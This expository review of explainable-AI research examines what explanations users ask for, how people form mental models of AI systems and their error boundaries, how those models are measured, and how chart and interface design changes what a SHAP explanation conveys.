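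Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. One system misses five tumours and raises no false alarms, so it is 99.5% accurate. Another finds all ten but raises 50 false alarms, so it is 95% accurate. A doctor who is afraid of missing a tumour should prefer the second, so she can't choose by accuracy alone. One of IBM's designers reported that doctors tolerated false alarms because they were afraid of missing a tumour.

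Counterfactual questions may have been rare because few commercial products offered such explanations, and people seldom ask for something they have never seen. After seeing the card, several designers thought of uses for it, such as letting a supply-chain manager compare the costs of different plans. The kind of product probably mattered too, since most of these systems served analysts and other professionals who make decisions, whereas a refused applicant has the best reason to ask "how to be that". A surprised user who asks "why?" also often means "why not what I expected?", so the top card and the lower one are less distinct than the ranking suggests.

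### Five reasons for asking

Liao and colleagues found five broad reasons people want explanations. The most common was to get evidence for a decision. The designer of the supply-chain tool explained that a manager who learns that something will be late needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. Nothing will help if the cause is the weather, but a quick phone call may fix a small problem.

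A SHAP chart for a late delivery might show a long bar for a storm and a short one for an unsigned customs form. The chart puts the storm first, which is right if the question is what moved the prediction most. A manager handling the delivery would rather see the form first, because he can get it signed. But signing it will help only if the missing signature is a real cause of the delay. SHAP scores can't establish that, so he still has to check by phone.

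Doctors who used the clinical decision-support system had a different complaint. Its designer said they disliked explanations of the system's rationale, which amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". They already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with the work around that choice. The designer therefore arranged the evidence in the order a doctor would look for it: a published paper, whether its patients resembled the doctor's own patient, and whether its findings favoured the treatment. This supports the recommendation without showing how the algorithm reached it. It suits a doctor choosing a treatment, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would need to know more about the algorithm.

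The second reason people want an explanation is to judge what a system can do, as in the hospital's question. They want to know this before they adopt a system, and again later so that they can watch for its weaknesses. The designer of the medical imaging system wanted to tell users the particular ways it failed. Liao and colleagues distinguish this aim, helping people to trust a system appropriately, from simply raising their trust. They add that product teams mostly worried about users trusting too little and hoped that explanations would improve adoption. Such teams have a motive to prefer explanations that persuade.

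Some users wanted to adapt their own behaviour to the system. Doctors asked how software extracted information from clinic notes so that they could write notes it would handle better, and users of the sales tool wanted to focus on the predictions most likely to be wrong. Others wanted to improve the system itself. If an explanation shows that the software has misidentified the phase of a job, the user can correct it.

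The fifth reason, ethical responsibility, came from the designers. They felt that people who build a tool owe an explanation to those it may harm, whether or not anyone asks. A ranking of users' questions can't capture such an obligation.

What people want explained depends on when they ask as well as why. They tend to ask about training data and output when they start using a system, and to ask "why" questions when it surprises them later. One designer could not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about an algorithm, though the doctor would probably want some confirmation of how it made decisions. Another said that extra explanation made a system fit less smoothly into doctors' work, and that a smooth fit mattered to them more than anything else. A card near the bottom of the ranking may therefore represent information that users badly need in their first week but not afterwards.

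### Other companies

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that all their interviewees worked for one organisation, mostly on products for high-stakes tasks, and that the designers spoke on users' behalf. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare, transport and social media. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers.

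They sorted the people around a model into three roles. Builders develop and test it. Breakers, who include subject specialists, product managers and legal auditors, look for faults in it. Consumers use its output. They found that people wanted explanations to check and improve a model, to make decisions and discover things, and to gain trust. These goals overlap heavily with the list from IBM, so the reasons on that list were probably not specific to one company.

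But Hong and colleagues also interviewed people who wanted the explanation more than the prediction. A data scientist at a social media company had trained a model to predict which users would return, mainly to learn what was associated with returning. Another interviewee had built a model to detect faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money and the manager will ask why it stopped, so the operator needs a reason, ideally one that also helps prevent the next fault.

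Many builders told Hong and colleagues that persuading others in the organisation to trust a model often took precedence in their interpretability work. A few implied that including an explanation was enough to reassure people, because it signalled "due diligence". An explanation can reassure people in this way even if they don't understand it or read it. The data scientists who trusted SHAP because other people used it were responding to a similar signal.

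The interviews also cast doubt on the low rank of counterfactual questions. At one bank, customers who were refused a loan needed a justification, but the sales representatives were often keener to know the reason, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors would rather know which aspects of a patient they could change than have the prediction explained. How to get a loan approved and what to change in a patient are both "how to be that" questions. IBM's designers may have heard such questions less often because their products were used for other tasks.

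The same healthcare data scientist also found that a list of the ten most important features was not very useful if doctors couldn't act on them, and it took several discussions to find the ones they could. A consultant observed that the top features were usually banal, and that the ones a business could influence started around fifth or sixth place. A designer who shows only the three longest bars in a feature-importance chart to save space may therefore leave out the features the user can act on.

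Most of this evidence is second-hand. The 22 participants included a doctor who worked with a model that predicts deaths in hospital, but only builders described the sales representatives and most of the other consumers.

### What users ask for themselves

In 2009, Lim and Dey used crowdsourcing to collect the public's questions about scenarios with context-aware applications, which respond to things they sense about a person's situation. People asked about inputs and outputs, how and why the application did something, why it did not do something else, what would happen if conditions changed, how certain it was, and how to control it. Liao and colleagues started from these categories, so the resemblance to IBM's list is not independent confirmation. It is more informative that they left control out of their nine categories, yet people in the interviews still asked how to change or improve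 the system.

A greater worry is that the cards suggested the questions. The designers listed their own questions first, but the 170 also include ones that came up later in the interviews. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) give some idea of how strongly such a list can influence what people ask. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, among them job seekers, employment counsellors, retired people, care workers and a doctor. Half had to decide whether an algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment should go into use, and the other half decided the same about a wristband that monitors older people's health. Participants could question the researcher for 15 minutes unaided, then for another 15 with a shortened version of the IBM question bank.

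Participants asked 388 questions. About 41% concerned the system's use or the circumstances of its introduction, which the question bank hardly covers. They asked whether you could shower with the wristband, whether a counsellor and a job seeker would still be able to talk things over, and what the people behind the system hoped to achieve. Most questions about data, many about technical details and every question about reliability came only after participants had seen the bank. Fourteen questions were about the meaning of machine-learning concepts, often because of the bank's wording. For example, one participant didn't understand "trained" in the question about what data the system was trained on.

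The list clearly prompted some of these questions. It is harder to say how many, because the unaided period always came first and no group had a second 15 minutes without the list. People may have turned to technical matters because they had settled the practical ones. They also raised some technical matters without prompting. Most questions about which facts the employment algorithm considered came before participants saw the list, and they asked about errors and limitations from the start.

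Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked, but the two systems they compared differed in too many ways to be sure of this. Five of 12 participants voted to adopt the employment algorithm, against 11 of 12 for the wristband, which suggests that the algorithm seemed riskier. However, people would also ask about a wristband's charging and waterproofing however safe it seemed. The study also can't test the high rank of "why" questions, because participants saw no individual predictions and the researchers had therefore removed questions about them from the question bank.

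In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) watched twelve art historians use an image-search system on museum collections. Each worked for about 25 minutes on a task from their own research and thought aloud. The researchers did not prompt them to talk about explanations. They then compared the transcripts with the 49 questions in the bank and found 11 questions that were missing from it.

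The art historians wanted to know which museum a picture came from, how many images the system could return, and why it displayed particular images before they had searched for anything. They asked who had made the system and whether it learned from what they did. Some questions were about the controls, so Sipos and colleagues added a user interface category. Liao and colleagues had left usability out of the question bank, but Sipos and colleagues object that users' needs count even if nobody yet knows how to meet them.

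Not every question about a button is a request for an explanation of the AI. A control that clears a selection is ordinary software, but one that changes how the system measures the similarity of two pictures will change the results, and a user who doesn't understand it can't interpret those results. The art historians saw both kinds of control on the same screen and had no reason to distinguish between them.

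In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They questioned 20 users, whose knowledge of birds and AI varied, and showed them mock-ups of possible explanations. According to Sipos and colleagues' summary, all the users wanted practical information that would help them work with the AI, while interest in its technical details came mostly from technical professionals. A birdwatcher might want to know, for example, whether a second photo from the side would be enough to identify the bird. These users' own answers support the third reason on IBM's list, adapting one's own use.

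The question bank fits chatbots and agents less well because its categories assume one case and one output, such as an applicant and a score. The 2021 design paper warned that other systems might raise new kinds of question. One IBM designer thought that "how to be that" explanations could teach chatbot users to phrase their queries better, and the art historians' question about whether a system learns from its users also applies to chatbots. An agent that works through a long task has no single prediction to explain, and its user may want to know why it took a particular step or which files it opened.

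### What would people do with the answer?

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports interviews with nine doctors and five computer-science teachers about what they would do with the information an AI system gave them. The doctors imagined a system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that places students in courses. Each participant thought aloud while looking at a mock screen. From the interviews, the paper compiles 12 categories of information and 60 actions that people would take based on it.

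About four of the 12 categories match the IBM cards: the facts behind an output, how different inputs would change it, the workings and accuracy of the model, and its data. Most of the others concern people and institutions. Participants wanted to know who had built the system and what qualifications they had, what other users had decided and why, how to get help, and how patients or students would be affected.

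Participants most often mentioned references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. This fits what the designer of IBM's clinical system had said six years earlier about doctors and evidence. But the mock screen had a search bar for such sources, which may have prompted the answers in the same way as the cards. Interest in alternative outcomes was much stronger than at IBM, and ten of the 14 participants wanted this information to learn what outcomes were possible.

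Mansi and colleagues divide the actions into three groups:

| Kind of action | Example | Times counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Comparing the output with one's own knowledge | 2,190 |
| In the world | Consulting a colleague | 270 |
| With the system | Opening a patient's record | 200 |

Mental actions make up 82% of the total. The method favours mental actions because people thinking aloud in front of a screen with no working buttons will mostly report thoughts. The figures count what participants said they would do, and no patient's dose changed as a result.

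The mental group also combines actions that designers should keep separate. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, could not name an action but said they would trust the application more. The catalogue lists this as an action, alongside checking whether the information is valid. Checking can expose a bad recommendation, but greater trust only helps if the system is trustworthy. A team that wants more customers could increase users' trust, and so support a listed action, without helping anyone to decide.

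Still, the interviews show why a performance figure can disappoint people who do care about mistakes, since it doesn't tell them how to get one corrected. One teacher found an accuracy value motivating. Another supposed that 95% was good, but wondered whether the people in the remaining 5% would know how to correct the error and what steps they could take. Participants wanted to know how to report a problem and what would happen next, and this information led to more actions in the world than any other category. One doctor wanted a reply to a medical question within 20 minutes. A teacher said that if a correction took a semester, she would lose faith in the system, because she had to place her students now.

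## How do users form a mental model of an AI system, and does a more accurate one help?

Users interpret what an AI system tells them using a mental model that began to form before they used it. They bring expectations from other software and from working with other people, and revise them when they see the system succeed or fail and when it offers an explanation. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, a theoretical review, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that both kinds of expectation are misleading for systems such as chatbots. People used to calculators expect the same input to give the same output, but language models often give different ones. Language models also often fail at easy problems despite solving hard ones, which people used to working with colleagues don't expect.

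### Old beliefs and first impressions

A mental model also affects what people take in from an explanation. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people a sheet listing all the information a music recommender had about each song. All of them at some point assumed it used information that wasn't on the sheet, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant had read the sheet several times before she asked whether the computer used the lyrics, and she had to read it again to conclude that it probably didn't. Lyrics matter to many listeners, so she may have found it hard to believe that a recommender wouldn't use them.

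The researchers also describe earlier work on software that predicted when office workers would be available. When users saw evidence that contradicted their beliefs about the software, they often tried to make it fit those beliefs.

First impressions can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), participants used a tool that recognises cooking activities in videos to check whether people in a kitchen were following a set of rules. The tool was good at checking some rules and bad at others, and the researchers varied which kind came first. People who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, yet they formed a more accurate idea of what it could do. People who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it but made fewer errors, because they relied more on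 their own judgement.

In this study, people's low opinion of the tool protected them from its mistakes, even though that opinion was partly wrong. This suggests that a more accurate mental model does not always lead to better decisions. The same low opinion would probably have hurt them on a task where the tool was better than they were.

Researchers can easily miss the order of events when they measure people only once. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a conceptual paper, criticizes research for still typically treating decision-makers as static recipients of AI recommendations, although their mental models change as they use a system.

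### Fifteen minutes of instruction

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether ordinary users can learn how a recommender works, and whether this helps them control it. They built AuPair, an internet radio service. A user started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, asking for something more energetic or adding rules, such as never playing songs from the 1980s. The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one had any background in computer science.

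All participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The researchers randomly chose 30 of them to receive another 15 minutes on how the system worked, including how it judged that two artists were similar and where it found words to describe them. Someone who knows this can work out that a specific term such as "Merseybeat" will steer the station better than a broad one such as "oldies". Participants then used AuPair as they liked for five days.

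To measure mental models, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like The Beatles. A correct answer earned one to four points, with more points if the person felt able to rule out more options. A wrong answer lost points on the same scale, so a confident mistake lost more points than a wrong guess. Total scores could range from −24 to 24.

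The group with extra instruction scored higher on accuracy than the group without it, both immediately after the tutorial and five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly over those five days of use, but the group without extra instruction became more confident in its own account of the system. Its confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the instructed group's 5.3.

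The benefits of a better mental model are harder to find in the data. The instructed group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and the final accuracy of people's mental models did not predict their satisfaction. Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on how much those models improved. People whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to think that adjusting the station had been worth the effort. However, improvement explained only 7% of the variation in those answers, and its link with satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The researchers also could not assign people to improve, so some people may have learned more because they enjoyed adjusting their stations.

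The instruction may have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose in 22 of the 30 people who received the instruction and in 16 of the 32 who did not. The researchers found a significant result by testing the 22 of 30 against an even split. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is weaker evidence.

The finding that people learn little from use alone does not hold for every system. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, 2026) reports that people's mental models of a translation system improved with practice, mainly because they learned from surface errors in the text. Those who knew some of the source language improved more. Users can easily see that a garbled sentence is a mistake, but they can learn little about what went wrong inside a recommender from a song that disappoints them.

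### Soundness and completeness

If people do not learn how a system works by using it, an explanation has to teach them, and its designer must decide how much to simplify. In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues distinguished between making an explanation less sound and making it less complete. Soundness, which is close to faithfulness, means that what the explanation says about the system is true. Completeness means that it covers the whole system.

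In the income example, a chart with only education's score of +0.9 would be sound but incomplete. Users could instead be told that the model awards points for education, age and hours, and that each extra year or hour always earns the same number. That explanation would be more complete because it mentions every feature, but less sound because it misdescribes how the model uses them.

The recommender in the study first searched about 200,000 listeners for those with tastes similar to the participant's and collected the artists they played. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as loudness and tempo, voted on which songs the participant would like. Participants had no background in computer science. They listened to up to eight recommended songs, consulted explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

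| Version | Explanation of the song choice | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a flow chart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners |
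| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule about one feature that imitated the 100 | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, the flow chart |

The researchers scored each mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. People with the first version got three of the four highest scores, including the top score of 8.4, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the first version to overwhelm people.

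High soundness on its own worked badly. People given the detailed trees studied them closely but looked at the other sheets less, and they expressed about twice as much uncertainty as people given simpler explanations. The three people who trusted their explanations least all had the low-soundness version. One participant with this version could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and nothing else, and was right to be suspicious because the real system used several features.

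Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but their study gives only weak support for this because it had four or five people per version. Part of the complete versions' advantage is also unsurprising, because they included a flow chart of the process that participants then had to describe. The more reliable lesson is that a shorter explanation is not always easier to understand. People filled the gaps with guesses, and those who had the less complete versions named an average of 6.3 features that the recommender did not use, compared with 4.6 for the others.

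People with better mental models of the recommender were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations, so the study does not show that understanding the system made it more useful. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied users may have had more reason to learn about it.

### Knowing when the system fails

Neither music study asked people to catch errors, which would be hard to define in a matter of taste. In medicine or lending, the most useful thing to know about a system may be when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A doctor might learn that a system fails on older patients with high blood pressure without knowing why. Her mental model would be good enough for deciding when to overrule the system, but it would not help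 an engineer repair it.

The researchers used a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, to study how people learn an error boundary. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could not judge this themselves because the right answers were random. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. They won 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for pressing the button.

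If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 4¢ − 0.2 × 16¢ = 0. A player who always presses the button also earns nothing, but one who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns $3.20 per 100 objects. Players can therefore expect to make money only by learning the error boundary.

One player's record shows how uneven this learning can be. Marvin was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to overrule Marvin on those but kept losing money on small blue ones. The player learned to overrule Marvin on the blue ones too, then made another mistake on a red one. The player's choices didn't suggest a single rule that ignored colour until after about 45 rounds. The researchers inferred these beliefs from the choices, so they can't be sure what the player was thinking.

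Players did better when a short rule described the errors of Marvin, the AI system, and worse when each object had more visible features. They also struggled when the errors were irregular. In one version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the others. In that version, about half the players made the best choice, and this share rose little over time.

Bansal and colleagues plausibly conclude from this that irregular errors are hard to learn, but such errors also reduced the reward for learning. Accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule now earned an average of 1 cent, down from 4, because 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1. Some players may have worked out the pattern and decided that the average gain was too small to justify the risk. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing quarter of players, to remove people who weren't trying. This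 may have excluded players who tried but could not find the rule, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research so far has compared different patterns of AI error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users about these patterns by writing short accounts of how a system performs on particular groups of cases, so that users don't have to discover its weaknesses through serious mistakes. This only works if the developers know the weaknesses themselves.

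### When an update moves the errors

Even an accurate mental model can become out of date. In an invented example, a loan officer handles 100 applications, of which 20 come from self-employed people, 20 from employees under 25 and 60 from other employees. The lender's AI system is wrong about all 20 self-employed applicants and right about everyone else. The officer has learned this, so she checks the self-employed applications by hand, always correctly, and follows the system on the rest, which makes all 100 decisions correct.

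The lender then installs a better model. It is right about every self-employed applicant but wrong about ten of the young employees. Nobody tells the officer, and she continues as before.

| | Old model | Update that moves the errors | Update that only removes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 20 self-employed applicants | 10 employees under 25 | 10 self-employed applicants |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
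| Errors the officer catches | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy of officer and model together | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The update makes the model more accurate, but the final decisions become less accurate because the officer now spends her time checking 20 correct answers and accepts ten wrong ones. The update in the last column is no more accurate than the one beside it, but it doesn't introduce errors where she has learned to trust the model.

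Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this property with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

The update that moves the errors scores 70/80, or 87.5%, and the other scores 100%. The researchers tested the effect in the Marvin game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Compared with players who had no update, those whose Marvin improved without making new kinds of error did better, while those whose Marvin improved but made new kinds of error did worse because they had to learn the error boundary again. Performance later settled down, so part of the harm was temporary. The harm could last much longer when people rarely find out which decisions were wrong, as might happen when a lender refuses applicants.

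Ordinary retraining can move many errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger dataset improved performance every time, but the new models' compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Developers can raise the score by changing what the training process tries to minimise:

new loss = L + λD

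L is the usual penalty for wrong answers. D applies that penalty again to cases the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty. Raising λ protects users' existing mental models but eventually lowers accuracy. In the experiments, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. They would still need to warn users about the remaining new errors.

### How do researchers measure a mental model?

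The studies so far have measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues asked how a system worked or how to control it, while Bansal and colleagues watched whether people knew when it would fail. Such differences run through the 88 studies that Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). The main methods give different kinds of evidence:

| Method | What a person might do with the income model | Main weakness |
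|---|---|---|
| Free description | Say how the model reaches a prediction, or teach a newcomer how it works | People may know more than they can put into words |
| Drawing or card sorting | Sketch how information moves through the system, or group its parts | Researchers have to interpret the result |
| Simulation test | Predict the output for a new person | A wrong belief can still give the right answer |
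| Counterfactual prediction | See one person's output, then predict it after a change in working hours | It tests only the changes that the researchers chose |

Asking people how well they understand a system is easier than any of these methods, but it can be misleading. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied how non-technical users worked out a model's overall behaviour from local explanations in an interface based on SHAP. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions and tested another 107 online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People commonly think they understand an everyday object such as a zip until they try to explain it.

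Asking people to explain how a system works does not always correct their illusion that they understand it. In the AuPair study, participants listed how they thought the recommender made its decisions before they rated their confidence, and the group without instruction still became more confident. They never learned whether their answers were right. People who can give a fluent but wrong explanation may take their fluency as evidence that they understand.

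### Do explanations help people to predict the output?

A simulation test avoids relying on people's own ratings, but it needs careful design. If most of a model's outputs are correct, people can score well by giving the right answer themselves, without knowing anything about the model. An explanation can also reveal the output. If it shows bars that add up to a positive total, for example, readers can work out that prediction without learning how to predict the next one.

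Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests to prevent this. (This is Mohit Bansal, not Gagan Bansal, who led the work on error boundaries.) The participants were undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, and the models classified film reviews and people's incomes. In the simulation test, participants studied examples with or without explanations, then predicted the model's outputs for new cases without explanations. The researchers included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so participants could not do well just by knowing the correct answers. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the model's output and sometimes an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case.

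In a comparison of five kinds of explanation, very few had clear benefits. LIME's feature scores helped people predict the output of models that used tabular data, such as the income model. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so a team that picks an explanation because users like it may choose one that doesn't help them understand the model.

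Helping people predict an AI's answers may not be enough either. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared a prediction task with the decision the AI was meant to support, which was whether a plate of food contained more than a certain share of fat. In one online experiment, people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In another, they judged the food themselves with the AI's help. Results from the first experiment did not predict results from the second, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed.

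For example, suppose an AI calls every meal low in fat, and 80 meals out of 100 really are. After a few meals, anyone can predict its answers perfectly. But a person who follows it will still be wrong about 20 meals, because knowing what it will answer does not help them find the exceptions. A prediction test also forces people to study the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can ignore it.

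The two kinds of knowledge are useful for different purposes. A job applicant who wants to know how software will treat a gap in her employment needs to predict its output, whether or not it is fair. The recruiter who uses the software needs to know when to disagree with its output.

### When do people predict a system well?

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithm's complexity matters less than researchers often assume. Nobody can follow the calculations inside a large language model, but most people could predict which posts it would classify as political. They propose that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions. The idea behind it must come easily to mind (available), its behaviour must amount to a single idea (compact),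 and the person and the algorithm must apply that idea in the same way (aligned).

The researchers tested this with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no explanation of how it worked. They practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher and were told whether they were right, then made more predictions without feedback.

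| What the algorithm ranked highest | Condition it failed |
|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | None |
| Well-written posts, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | None |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | Available |
| Well-written or badly written posts, depending on their likes | Compact |
| Posts with the most likes, after adding random noise to the counts | Aligned |

People predicted the algorithm correctly 85% of the time when it met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it did not. Guessing would give 50%. The hardest to predict of the algorithms that met the conditions had a score of 79.6%, above the 61.6% for the easiest of the others. People rarely thought of counting pronouns, although a computer can do it easily.

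The result is strong, but the third condition is close to a definition of predictability, since no mental model can fully predict the order of posts if it depends partly on random noise. The first two conditions are more informative. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met each condition, and had to invent some odd algorithms to cover every combination. Most real systems would meet the conditions only to some degree.

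These conditions resemble those in the Marvin game, where players did better when the rule describing the errors was short and had few exceptions. But Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting an AI's behaviour is a different task from detecting its errors, and their participants never had to judge whether a ranking was good.

Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Only 133 of the 1,250 descriptions were largely or completely correct, and 125 of those came from people whose algorithm met all three conditions. The paper reports that these 125 were 61% of the people with such algorithms, but five algorithms with about 50 people each would make the share about half. Participants whose descriptions were completely correct predicted 97.5% of the rankings.

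About 8% of participants predicted the algorithm's choices correctly at least 80% of the time, although their account of how it worked matched it weakly or not at all. If an algorithm counts likes, for example, a person who thinks it counts retweets will still be right about most pairs of posts, because posts with many likes usually have many retweets. They will be wrong about a post that many people liked but few retweeted. A simulation test made of ordinary cases will not reveal this mistake, so researchers need to include cases where the two beliefs lead to different predictions.

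The participants received no explanations, so the study cannot show how much an explanation would have helped. It does suggest that a single sentence would probably be enough for the pronoun algorithm, because anyone can count pronouns once they know to look. Popowski and colleagues suggest that feature attribution can help in this way by directing attention to the right inputs. An algorithm that combines several unrelated ideas would be harder to explain, and no explanation could make random noise predictable.

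### Mental models of generative systems

Generative systems make it harder for users to form a mental model and for researchers to measure it. A feed algorithm ranks one post above another, so a user's prediction of the order can be right or wrong. An image generator can produce different pictures from the same prompt, and an agent may take many steps across files and websites. A person can have a good idea of what such a system tends to do without being able to predict a particular output. Sanchez and colleagues therefore ask, in a workshop proposal, which methods for studying mental models still suit these systems. They plan to have researchers work in pairs to draw out each other's mental models of a coding agent or an image generator, then compare what the different methods reveal.

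In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), Liu, Kwan and colleagues began by watching eight artists and hobbyists use Leonardo AI, an image generator. Most preferred to learn by trial and error. One thought AI was "pretty straightforward", but also said it would help to know what the "creativity strength" setting meant. The setting controls how far the result departs from the user's original picture. Someone who takes the name literally might raise it, hoping for a more imaginative picture, and lose the composition they wanted to keep. Another participant did not understand half the terms on the screen and typed in the box that looked meant for typing.

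People can find a method that works by trial and error without learning why it works. Liu and colleagues warn that such methods may not transfer to another tool or a later version of the same one. The loan officer had the same problem after the update, but someone using an image generator may have no clear record of what the old version got right.

In a follow-up survey of 159 artists and hobbyists, third-party tutorials were the most popular way to learn, followed closely by self-experimentation. Confusing terminology was one of the main reasons people avoided tutorials. The researchers then wrote simple, jargon-free visual guidance on how image generators work and tried it with 17 people. Participants said the guidance helped them understand the AI, but many still preferred to experiment because they felt guidance could limit their creativity.

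That preference is reasonable for someone looking for ideas, since an unexpected picture may be better than the one they had in mind, but it would be a poor way to learn how a medical system fails. Liu and colleagues recommend explanations that people can open or ignore while they work, and doubt that more tutorials would solve the problem.

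## How does the interface change what an explanation means?

A designer can change what people conclude from an explanation without changing the model or its scores, by choosing a different chart, adding a paragraph beside the chart or leaving out one feature. Small choices elsewhere in an interface matter too. For example, the name of a single setting confused an artist who was learning to use an image generator.

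### One set of scores, three displays

The model gives the applicant in the lending example a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the lender wants at least 60%. SHAP scores her education at +0.9, her age at +0.7 and her working hours at −0.2. A designer could show her these scores as a chart, a sentence or a slider.

| Display | What she sees | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked bar chart | A long bar for education, a shorter one for age and a stub for hours | Education decided the result, and hours hardly matter |
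| Sentence | "Your education and age raised your score, but your working hours lowered it." | Her hours are the problem |
| What-if slider | A control for weekly hours, with a marker that turns green at 60% | She will get the loan if she works more |

The bar chart puts education first, which doesn't help the applicant because it already counts in her favour.

The sentence leaves out the numbers. It sets her hours against her education and age as if they were equally strong, but education's score is more than four times as large. It also sounds like a criticism of how much she works, although the score isn't one.

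The slider adds the lender's threshold, which reverses the order of importance. The threshold is a probability of 60%, or log-odds of about 0.41, and her score is 0.3. She would reach it by recovering just over half of the 0.2 she lost for her hours, so the factor with the shortest bar on the chart is now enough to change the loan decision.

But a slider can also mislead her. If the designer builds it from the SHAP scores alone, it will miss any effect of her hours on the other two scores. To avoid this, the software has to send the altered record back to the model. Even then, the slider shows what the model would predict for someone who already works longer hours and is otherwise identical. It doesn't account for the fact that an applicant who takes extra shifts may have to give up an evening course.

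These conclusions are guesses based on how the displays work, so a lender would need to test them on real applicants before choosing one.

### Scales, colours and unexplained numbers

Charting software often stretches the axis to fit the longest bar. Suppose another applicant has scores of +0.09, +0.07 and −0.02. Her chart would look the same as the first applicant's, although education would lift her from 25% to only about 27%, compared with 45% for the first applicant. Readers have to check the axis to notice the difference, and many of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched in 2020 did not.

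Colour causes similar trouble when its meaning changes between charts. In the SHAP package's usual colours, a red bar on a local chart means that a feature raised the prediction, and a blue bar means that it lowered it. The package's "beeswarm" chart, a global explanation, has one dot per person for each feature. A dot's horizontal position shows the score, and its colour shows whether the person's value for the feature is high (red) or low (blue). A red dot on the left therefore means that a high value lowered that person's prediction, but a reader who has just learned that red means "raised" will think the value raised it.

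Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, point out that a beeswarm chart uses position and colour to show importance, direction, size and the density of the data at once. They asked 128 people, recruited online, to rate how well they understood seven models from different kinds of chart. The beeswarm had the lowest average rating, 3.3 out of 5, and a short biography with highlighted words had the highest, 4.3. The type of chart may not be the only reason for this difference, because each type explained a model on a different subject. The beeswarm explained a manufacturing model, and the researchers had copied its feature names unchanged from the source.

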